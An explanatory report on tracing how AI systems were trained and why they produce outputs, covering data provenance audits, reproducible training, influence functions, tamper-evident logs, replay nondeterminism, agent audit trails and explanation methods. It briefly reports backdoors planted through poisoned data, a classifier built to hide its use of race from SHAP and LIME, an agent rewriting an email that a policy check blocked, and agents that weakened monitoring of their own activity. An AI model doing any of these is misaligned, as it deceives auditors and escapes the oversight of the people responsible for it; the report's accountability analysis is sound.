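Cesarano and Monperrus also concluded that no independent party can recompute a trained model, but the company Gensyn produced a counterexample later the same year. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights whose training anyone can replay bit for bit on different makes of hardware. To make this possible, the team fixed the order of the training text and made every machine add numbers in the same order and draw the same random numbers. It also published a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps. Replaying the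 whole run on one ordinary computer isn't feasible, so the team proposes that many volunteers each check a few steps.

The exactness made training about five times slower than with standard, optimised software, and the run took nearly a month on 48 high-end chips. Partly for this reason, the team used a tenth as much text as was used to train OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. A successful replay would prove that the weights came from the published data and code, but not where the data came from. Gensyn took its text from four public collections and mostly relied on their makers' filtering, so tracing the data further depends on those makers' records.

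### How well developers document their data

The best evidence on data provenance comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers that audits popular datasets by hand. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. Where the hosting site Hugging Face gave a licence, its category of permitted use differed from that of the author's own licence in 66% of the cases analysed, and was often more permissive. Hosting sites listed 72% of licences as unspecified, and the auditors reduced this share to 30% by tracing each dataset back through papers and code repositories. Much of the missing information therefore existed, but had been lost as people copied and repackaged the data.

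A later, larger audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. It found no licence information for 19% of text, 14% of speech and 36% of video datasets. The closest earlier figure is the 30% of datasets that still lacked licence information after tracing, so documentation of text may have improved somewhat, though the sample had also changed.

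A dataset's licence often did not reflect the restrictions on its sources. For 79% of the text, measured by volume, the dataset had a permissive licence or none, while at least some of its sources restricted commercial use. Many of these restrictions came from companies such as OpenAI, whose terms limit how people may use their models' outputs. Among datasets that contained AI-generated text, the most common generator was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15%. A developer who trains a new model on one of those datasets cannot say exactly which version of ChatGPT generated the text.

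Using download records from Hugging Face, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. They also describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress or adapt other people's models. Three of these organisations accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, so a user may be two or three steps removed from whoever chose the training data.

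*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have their training data listed in the standard field. Many of the rest may be experiments that nobody uses. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) excluded models that no user had liked, unless a liked model descended from them. They could link about a quarter of the remaining 152,246 models to a dataset, and could match only 10,193 of the 12,514 dataset names they found to an actual dataset.

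Developers do not always document a new model as well as its predecessor. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, compared successive versions of ten families of language models. The newer version met fewer of their disclosure criteria in 11 of 24 comparisons and more in six. The report on Meta's first Llama model named its data sources and their proportions, but later Llama reports gave only broader categories. Islam and Zaman measured what developers published. Their figures probably overstate how much information is missing, because a company may well hold internal records that it would show to a regulator.

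Some developers publish nearly everything about how their models were made. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model whose training datasets are all available for download, with their versions and licences, and which has a separate checkpoint for each stage of its later training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model with 16 billion weights, released with its code, data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage. The model's benchmark results match or exceed those of models of comparable size whose makers disclose less. Developers can therefore document a neural network fully without an obvious loss of quality, at least at this size.

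### Which training examples led to an output?

Even a complete record of the training data doesn't show which examples mattered for a given output. The bank might want to know whether one unusual old application pushed the refused woman's score over the limit. The direct test is *leave-one-out retraining*, in which the bank deletes that application, retrains the network from scratch and compares her new score with the old one.

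Each such run covers only one application, so the bank would need 100,000 further runs to rank all 100,000. At a minute each, they would take about 69 days, which is tedious but possible. For Open-1B, a single run took nearly a month, and the data included 332 million documents.

The test takes even more computation because results vary by chance between training runs, so one comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing example. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing outputs in large models, tested the removal of just 50 examples from a small language model's training data. Repeating everything with 50 random starting points required training 2,550 models.

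*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. For a training example *z* and a case of interest *z′*, the estimate is:

**Δ ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*z′*)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*z*)**

- Δ is the estimated change in the loss on *z′* if the developer removed *z* and retrained. A positive value means the network would do worse on *z′* without *z*.
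- *n* is the number of training examples.
- ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient, a list of the slopes ∂*L*/∂*w* for every weight, calculated on *z* alone. ∇*L*(*z′*) is the same list for *z′*.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight changes, averaged over the training data. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the missing pull of *z* into an estimate of how far the weights would move.
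- ᵀ turns the first list on its side, so that the multiplication ends in a single number.

All of these use the weights of the finished network. The refused woman never got a loan, so the bank has no repayment record from which to calculate a loss. It would have to use the slopes of her score instead, and Δ would then estimate the change in the score.

The Hessian's size is the main practical obstacle. The bank's network has 5,569 adjustable numbers, so its Hessian has about 31 million entries, which a laptop can handle. The Hessian of a model with a billion adjustable numbers would have 10^18 entries. Researchers therefore approximate the Hessian or compress the gradients, which adds further error.

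The method also has weaknesses that more computing power would not remove. The formula is derived for a network whose training has settled at the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley in the loss. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), developers rarely train networks that far, and the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, where the inverse may not exist or may give misleading results. The estimates are very sensitive to the randomness of retraining, and they can miss the combined effect of a group of examples. If twenty nearly identical applications trained the network to treat recent movers less favorably, removing any one would change little, so each would get a low influence score.

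Tests of influence estimates on language models have given mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the measured effects of removing or reweighting the data. In some benchmarks reviewed in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), an ordinary keyword search found the relevant training examples better than gradient-based methods did, while in others it did worse. An investigator could reasonably use influence scores to decide which examples to inspect first, but the scores are weak evidence that a particular example caused a particular decision.

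### Searching the training text

Another approach is to look for the model's words in its training data. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open OLMo models. It uses an index of 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 3.2 billion documents. The index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, so a computer can find a phrase quickly, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary.

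The tool finds passages in each answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length, on a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user could open web pages in the training data that contained the same words.

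The match shows only that the words overlap. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as the cause of the answer or as supporting evidence for it. The search misses paraphrases, so the model may have learned the fact from many other pages that worded it differently. It also misses code with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested code with renamed variables and found that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens. The tool would also be of little use for the bank's lending network, which produces a number rather than text that could be matched.

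This kind of search is still useful in a dispute about copying, where the overlap itself is the issue. But it requires the full training data, so outsiders can't run it on most commercial models.

### Proving claims about data that stays private

Developers often have reasons not to publish their data. It may contain personal information, or the developer may have licensed it under terms that forbid disclosure. Several techniques could let an outsider check claims about such data, but they differ greatly in the resources they require and in what they can prove.

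The least demanding method is a signed lineage record. The developer lists the datasets and earlier models that went into a new model, identifies each by its hash and signs the list digitally. An inspector who later sees the data in private can use the hashes to confirm that it is the same data. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may have been false from the start. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an attacker who takes over a training cluster and produces a sabotaged model with valid signatures. Two standards for signed software records, in-toto and SLSA, assume repeatable steps with a single parent, so they don't yet fit distilled or merged models.

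A stronger method is to check the training itself. In *proof-of-learning*, the developer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier reruns selected parts to see whether they produce nearly the same weights. A related method, proof-of-training-data, tests whether the model was trained on the declared dataset. The verifier must accept near matches because ordinary reruns differ. Donaghy and colleagues argue that this tolerance could allow a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger activates. Gensyn sells a competing approach, but the objection is plausible because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

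Exact replay removes the need for near matches. A developer could presumably use it with private data by giving access only to an auditor bound by confidentiality. The developer would have to accept the fivefold training cost, and the auditor would have many steps to check. If someone had tampered with a single step of Open-1B's training, an auditor who replayed 1,000 steps chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of catching it.

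A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation followed stated rules, and in principle anyone can check it without learning anything about the inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines these proofs with provenance records. The records establish which datasets the developer was allowed to use, and the proofs establish which examples the developer did use. This covers fine-tuning, which takes far less computing than training a large model from scratch. Another possibility is to use special chips that certify which program they are running, but according to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody has yet made this work at the scale of the largest training runs.

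### What a strict rule would hit hardest

If a regulator required a complete and checkable development record for every model, the bank's lending network would probably meet the requirement with some extra paperwork. Some other common practices would make the requirement harder to meet.

Unrecorded web scraping is the clearest case where the making of a neural network can't be traced. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may visit, and these instructions can change. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) reports that in less than a year, robots.txt files newly restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and in other major collections. A developer that didn't record when it took a page cannot later show that the site allowed it at the time. Better records would solve this for future scraping but not for older collections. Some developers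 may also prefer not to keep records, because an honest one could become evidence in a lawsuit. About 70% of the speech and video in the datasets that Longpre, Singh and colleagues audited came from YouTube, whose terms prohibit outside parties from scraping it.

A strict rule would also affect anyone who builds on an undocumented model. The bank could record which model file it downloaded for its chatbot and everything it did afterwards, but it could not supply the original developer's data records. It would have to get those records from the developer, switch to a fully open model or train its own. Most companies can't train their own, so the rule would in effect fall on the relatively few that train large models from scratch.

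Systems that keep learning while in use raise a different problem, because there is no finished model to document. If the bank updated its chatbot every night from the day's conversations, it would create 365 versions a year, each with its own training data. Storage would be manageable, since a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes and a year of nightly copies about 51 terabytes. Testing and approving a new version every day would be much harder, and harder still if the model changed after every conversation. The bank could instead collect the conversations and release a tested update once a month, but the chatbot would then take up to a month to learn from its mistakes.

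## Can a single output be traced after the fact?

If the bank logged the right things, it can later establish what its network received, which version ran, what score came out and what the staff did with it, but the log will not show why the network produced that score. With a chatbot, or an agent that works through several companies' software, the bank may not even be able to establish what happened, because other organisations hold much of the record.

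### The log of one refused loan

Suppose the network gives the woman a score of 0.12, a loan officer refuses her application, and she complains six months later. By then the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs would be running out, so assume that the bank keeps them longer. A useful entry would hold these fields:

| Field | Her entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:07 | Which lending policy applied |
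| Input | Her twenty figures, as the network received them | Whether someone mistyped her income |
| Model version | The hash of the file of weights | Whether the approved version was running |
| Settings | Refuse above 0.10; version of the code that prepares the figures | Whether someone had moved the limit |
| Retrieved documents | None (for the mortgage chatbot, the policy pages it looked up) | Whether the system used an outdated page |
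| Output | 0.12 | Whether the letter she got matches the score |
| Human action | Officer 118 refused after 40 seconds | Whether anyone reviewed the case |

The twenty figures take up 160 bytes at eight bytes each. With labels, identifiers and hashes in readable text, an entry might reach two kilobytes. A million decisions would then need about two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A chatbot's log is larger because it contains whole conversations and the documents the chatbot consulted. At 50 kilobytes each, a million conversations would take up 50 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store.

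According to Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), companies that connect to an outside AI service often record inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the thresholds. If the supplier has updated the model since, the company may be unable to say which configuration produced a contested result.

With the full entry, the bank can prove that the network received a certain income figure, that the approved version ran and that the officer followed the score. It can't prove that the figure was correct, since the log holds only what someone typed. The 40 seconds suggest that the officer didn't think about the case for long, but they don't prove it.

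### Running the decision again

The bank can also test the record by *replay*, running the same model version on the same input to check that it gives the recorded output. If the network again produces 0.12, the entry is at least consistent. If it produces 0.07, the log has the wrong version or input, or lacks a setting that affected the output. The what-if explanations that the EU Court of Justice suggested also require rerunning the network.

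Replay is easy for the lending network. Its 5,569 adjustable numbers fit in a file of about 22 kilobytes, so the bank can keep every version it has used. Another computer might give a score that differs in the seventh decimal place, but this would matter only to an applicant whose score was almost exactly at the limit.

Language models are harder to replay. A chatbot usually picks each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. The same prompt should then produce the same answer every time, but on ordinary servers it often doesn't.

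### How other people's requests change an answer

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first step gives 1,004, which the computer rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
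- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first step gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which the computer rounds to 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a program that added the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and got 102 different results.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's results for the same request vary mainly because the server's workload varies. To save time, a server processes several people's requests together in a batch. Users can't control what else is in the batch, and its size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics chip can do all the additions for its own share of the work. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then combine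 the parts. That changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. Engineers had commonly blamed the cores for working in parallel and finishing in an unpredictable order, but the usual calculations in a language model give identical results if the server handles exactly the same set of requests again.

The difference is usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then change too.

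Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the team changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 new answers were identical.

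The fix made responses slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software.

Others have since reduced the overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that mode's overhead at about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text the fast way, recomputing it in a fixed order, and discarding any tokens that don't match before the user sees them. The overhead is then roughly proportional to the share of requests that need a repeatable answer, so the bank could use this method for mortgage advice and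 skip it for questions about opening hours.

These modes don't yet guarantee an exact replay. *Vosti* (2026) tested the ones in SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, and found mismatches in both when the server divided a prompt differently or reused work from an earlier request. The mismatches were in the numbers the model uses to pick its tokens, so they wouldn't always change the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips can also change answers, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning. For a reliable replay after six months, the bank would have to log the hardware and the serving software, and still have access to both. If the bank rents the model from a provider that has since retired it, no replay is possible.

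A failed replay of a chatbot's answer is therefore weak evidence of tampering, unless the bank ran the model in a mode it knows to be repeatable. The log must also contain the answer itself, because the bank can't count on regenerating it.

### Logs that reveal tampering

The bank may have a motive to edit its log after a complaint. In a *tamper-evident* log, each entry carries a hash calculated from its own contents and from the hash of the entry before it:

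**hash of entry 501 = SHA-256(contents of entry 501 + hash of entry 500)**

SHA-256 is a standard formula for calculating such fingerprints, or hashes. If someone later raises the woman's card balance in entry 500, the hash of that entry changes and no longer matches entry 501. An auditor finds the mismatch by recalculating the chain from the beginning.

A bank that controls the whole log could still change entry 500 and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the most recent entries. Digital signatures stop outsiders from doing this, but not the bank if it holds the signing key. Regularly depositing the latest hash with an outside timestamping service helps more, since the bank can't change that copy. Even then, the chain, like a signed lineage record, can't show that an entry was true when the bank wrote it.

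*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a design for such a chain for language models. In one scenario, very close to the bank's, a mortgage chatbot recommends a product, and months later a customer complains that underwriters found it unsuitable. In this design, the software used for training, testing, launch and daily operation sends every important event to one shared chain. Each event has the same basic fields, including the time, who or what acted, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

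Human decisions go into the same chain, which in effect joins the development record to the event log. An entry may record that a manager approved a launch for a limited group of customers, or that someone waived a test and gave a reason. An investigator could then see that an engineer changed the chatbot's instructions two days before the conversation, and that nobody approved the change.

Companies that don't want to show each other their full logs can exchange signed references to individual entries instead. For example, a model supplier could give a bank a reference to an entry in the supplier's log, along with the model version and a few hashes. An auditor could later check the reference against that log.

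Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to show that the design works with common tools, but they did not test it in a real organisation. They write that an audit trail offers "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation", so the bank would still have to examine the conversation and interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice.

### A robot that records its alternatives

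*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes TRACE, a design in which a warehouse robot logs its reasons as well as events. The robot records the sensor readings behind each decision, what it inferred from them, which actions it considered and why it chose one. In one simulated case, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log included the distance, the estimated risk of collision and a note that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least two metres away.

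Temel tested the design on 500 simulated decisions in five situations, such as a forklift on a collision course, and scored it on three metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence traceability | Share of the factors in a decision that the log links to a sensor reading | 98.6% |
| Temporal continuity | Share of the time without gaps in the log | 99.0% |
| Decision reconstructability | Share of decisions with the action, the alternatives and the rationale all logged | 98.1% |

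The last figure is doubtful, because Temel also reports that 23 of the 500 decisions could not be fully reconstructed, which would make it 95.4%. The scores depend on failure rates that Temel wrote into the simulation, such as a 2% chance that the rationale gets cut off. Nobody has yet tested the design on a physical robot or asked accident investigators whether such logs help them.

The design can log reasons because the robot chooses its action by comparing a list of options against stated conditions. Neural networks can be used to recognise objects, but the log doesn't show why a network classified a certain shape as a pedestrian. A network that turned camera images directly into steering commands would have no list of options to record.

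Storage also becomes expensive here. Temel estimates two to five kilobytes per decision, about the same as the loan entry, but the robot makes ten decisions a second. A fleet of 100,000 robots would produce over 30 million gigabytes in six months before compression. Temel suggests keeping full detail for 24 hours, and after that only for decisions that someone or something has flagged. If a worker reported an injury a week after it happened and the decisions involved had not been flagged, the investigator would find only a summary.

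### Agents that work across several companies

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of steps towards a goal, often by operating other software. The bank might use one to collect an applicant's documents, order a credit report, run the lending network and draft the reply. The record of one refusal could then be split up like this:

| Organisation | What it can record | What it may be unable to see |
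|---|---|---|
| Bank | The application, the final letter, the officer's decision | The steps and model versions inside services it buys |
| Supplier of the agent software | Prompts, tool calls, failed attempts | Changes that the model provider makes |
| Model provider | The model version and server settings | What the bank did with the answer |
| Credit agency | The data it sent and where they came from | How much they counted in the refusal |

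The woman complains to the bank, which has the legal duty to answer her. Jankov and Piernot point out that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. The bank can get the missing evidence only if its contracts give it a right to it and the suppliers still have it after six months.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a log with many entries can still miss the important part. For example, one agent may pass a task to a second, which picks an outside tool that returns confidential data. If the log holds only the second agent's call to the tool, nobody can tell who started the task. In another example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. A log of only the sent email would omit the blocked first attempt.

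They also point out that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the bank requires an officer to approve every refusal before the letter goes out, but the log has no field for approvals, no one can tell from the other entries whether the agent complied.

Keeping better records seems to add little delay. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing it to a tamper-evident log added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But few developers seem to keep such logs. Only two of the approaches the team surveyed protected their records against tampering.

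*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents keep the records consistent across companies. This leaves no one responsible for that consistency when two companies' agents deal with each other directly and nobody coordinates both.

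*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) addresses that case. The first company's agent signs its request, and the second company checks the request and records the action it allows in its own signed chain. The entry lists the agent, the model, the time and the tool. Unless the signing key has been stolen, the first company can't later deny that its agent made the request. But the entry contains only a hash of the request's details, so the details can be recovered only if one of the companies kept them.

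OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity, so a log needs protection from the system it records as well as from people.

### The draft logging standard

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, are writing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard that should make the AI Act's loosely worded logging duty more concrete. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), lists the components a log entry can have, such as a timestamp, source, event type, data and severity level. It also lists the occasions for logging, which can come from normal operation (such as a user's request or an unusual input), automatic checks for bias or attacks, or human intervention.

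The draft leaves most choices to the organisation, which must select events according to risk and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It requires traceability between entries only where necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Its definition of auditability, like that of Verma and colleagues, does not require reasons for a decision.

National bodies voted on the draft standard until February 2026. At the last report, in June, it was still unfinished but had reached the final draft stage (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). A companion European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), had just gone out for comment. It builds on ISO/IEC 24970, and once the EU has formally recognised it, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the Act's logging rules. The listing for the European edition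 of ISO/IEC 24970 gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the logging duty takes effect for lenders.

### Keeping logs under privacy law

The woman's log entry contains her income, debts and address history. The GDPR requires the bank to collect only the personal data it needs and keep it only as long as necessary, but an investigator would like complete inputs to be kept for as long as possible.

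ISO/IEC 24970 tells organisations to identify the applicable privacy rules and justify the resulting limits on what they log. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, outsiders may receive logs only if they can store them securely and delete them when no longer needed. Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to prefer metadata to raw text and to redact sensitive passages. They also warn against using logs to monitor employees, which is possible when each entry shows how many seconds an officer spent on a case.

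These precautions can defeat the purpose of the log. If the bank removes everything that identifies the woman, it can't find her entry when she complains, and if it rounds her figures, it can't replay the decision. Deletion also seems to conflict with a hash chain, because a missing entry looks like tampering.

The bank can avoid the second conflict by keeping her figures in a separate, restricted database and putting only their hash in the chain. It can then delete the figures and leave the chain intact. Someone could work out a few figures by trying likely combinations until the hash matched, so the bank should mix in a secret random number before calculating the hash, and delete that number along with the figures. After the deletion, the bank can still prove that it made a decision at 10:42 on 3 March and that nobody has altered the entry since. It can no longer check whether the decision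 was right, so it would be sensible to keep the figures at least until she can no longer bring a legal claim.

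## Can anyone say why a network gave a particular output?

For a small network like the bank's, an analyst can calculate exactly how the score responds to each of the refused woman's figures. However, several methods exist for turning those calculations into reasons, and they can disagree. For large language models, researchers can trace part of what happened inside the model, but only on some prompts. The model's own written account of its reasoning is the easiest explanation to get, but it often leaves out what changed the answer.

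### Dividing the score among her figures

Some tools work from outside the network, changing the inputs and observing how the output changes. The best-known method for data in tables uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017, in a tool called SHAP.

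The bank first chooses someone to compare the woman with, for example a typical borrower who scores 0.05. She scored 0.12, so there is a difference of 0.07 to explain. Suppose the two people differ only in their card balance and in whether they moved recently. The bank runs the network on all four combinations:

| Figures taken from the woman | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Card balance only | 0.07 |
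| Recent move only | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.12 |

Her card balance adds 0.02 if she hasn't moved and 0.06 if she has, so it has no single effect that the bank could simply report. Shapley's solution is to add her figures one at a time, in every possible order, and take the average:

**φ = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* + this figure) − *v*(*S*)]**

Here *S* is the set of her figures already added, and *v*(*S*) is the network's score with those figures and the typical borrower's values for the rest.

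- With the balance first, the balance adds 0.02 and the move then adds 0.05.
- With the move first, the move adds 0.01 and the balance then adds 0.06.

The balance therefore gets (0.02 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.04 and the move gets (0.05 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.03, which add up to the 0.07. If all twenty figures differed, there would be about a million combinations, which is manageable for such a small network. A photograph has far too many combinations to try, so the software tries a sample and estimates the rest.

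These numbers are easy to misread. According to the table, if she had a typical card balance, her score would fall by 0.06, not 0.04, and she would get the loan. The numbers also depend on whom the bank compares her with. If it chooses a borrower who has also just moved, and who scores 0.06, the balance accounts for the whole difference and the move for none of it. The bank could defend either comparison, but only the original one would produce a letter that mentions her address.

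The what-if statements that the EU Court of Justice suggested are easier to check, because anyone with the saved network can rerun it. But they aren't unique either. The bank could truthfully tell her that a lower balance would have got her the loan, or that staying at her old address would have.

### Explanations that miss what the model used

Researchers can test whether such tools give true reasons by building a model whose reasons they already know. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME, an alternative to SHAP, makes many slightly altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. These copies often differ slightly from real data, so the team built a classifier that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless factor whenever an input looked artificial. LIME's explanations then mostly named the harmless factor.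 SHAP was harder to fool, but the trick often worked on it too. A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on these explanations alone if the company might have something to hide.

The tools can also fail when nobody is cheating. For images, many produce a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps can't have depended much on the training. They looked convincing largely because they traced the outlines of objects.

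*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared popular explanation methods on the same models and found that they often identified different inputs as the most important. The data scientists interviewed for the study had no principled way to choose between the methods.

More computing power would not remove all of these problems. Huang and Marques-Silva showed in 2023 that even exact Shapley values can rank an input irrelevant to a decision above one that matters. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), they and Létoffé proposed a new definition that avoids the known failures. That may help, but a bank can now choose between two definitions of the same quantity, which may give different reasons for the same refusal.

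A regulator could set the method and the comparison in advance, so banks couldn't pick whichever explanation suited them. The reasons would then at least be consistent between applicants, but someone could still object that another reasonable method would have given different reasons.

### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against using this approach for important decisions in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and people affected by a decision can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in their case.

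This would be a weak argument if readable models made many more mistakes, but Rudin denied that they generally do. One of her examples was COMPAS, the secret score for predicting reoffending. On data from Florida, a program that searches for short lists of rules produced one that was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
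- anyone with more than three prior offences

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. A defendant can check this by hand and spot an error in her record. But COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, so the comparison does not show that readable models can match neural networks.

In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked teams to build a black box that predicted whether people would repay home-equity loans, and then to explain it. Rudin's group instead entered a model that people could read directly. It was about as accurate as the best black boxes, so the contest showed nothing like the hypothetical accuracy gap in the TechTarget article.

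Rudin's explanation is that many models usually fit a table of data almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. She proposed forbidding black boxes only for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well, which would still allow neural networks where no readable model does as well.

The evidence on tables has since become somewhat less favourable to her. In 2025 Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat the strongest earlier methods on many datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Those earlier methods were mostly black boxes too, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy the bank would lose by using a readable model. The bank can find out by training both kinds of model on most of its 100,000 applications and comparing them on the rest.

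A network's output is harder to explain when its input is images or language. The twenty columns in a loan application each have a meaning, such as income, but a photograph has millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, point out that a deep network learns its own features, and can have billions of them, rather than using features that people defined in advance. Developers can distil a large model into a smaller one, but according to the paper the smaller model performs worse and is still too complex to understand.

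Rudin and others have tried to extend the idea to images, with networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. People can look at the matched parts, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar. The mortgage chatbot has no readable substitute comparable to a short list of rules. A strict requirement for readable models would therefore probably do little harm to lenders' scoring, but it would rule out most current uses of language models in the same bank.

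### Tracing a language model's steps

Some researchers try to trace the computation inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had first worked out that the state was Texas or had just memorised a similar sentence.

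Their method, *circuit tracing*, has four steps:

1. They train a second, more readable model that imitates most of the original's internal activity. It uses 30 million "features", each of which is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. They run the prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature pushed the others and the output. Separate "error nodes" stand for whatever the imitation failed to reproduce.
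3. They remove the weak connections and group related features by hand. The result is a diagram of the main steps.
4. They go back to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

For the Dallas prompt, the diagram showed Dallas leading to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leading to Austin. It also showed a shortcut alongside these two steps. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento". This is fairly strong evidence that the Texas step was real and affected the answer. An outside tool such as SHAP could have shown only that the word "Dallas" mattered.

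Lindsey and colleagues also described to the model a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The tracing showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When the team suppressed those features, the model suggested poor appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor could use such an account of a diagnosis, but the team chose a textbook case and warned against trusting a model on this basis without a medical expert.

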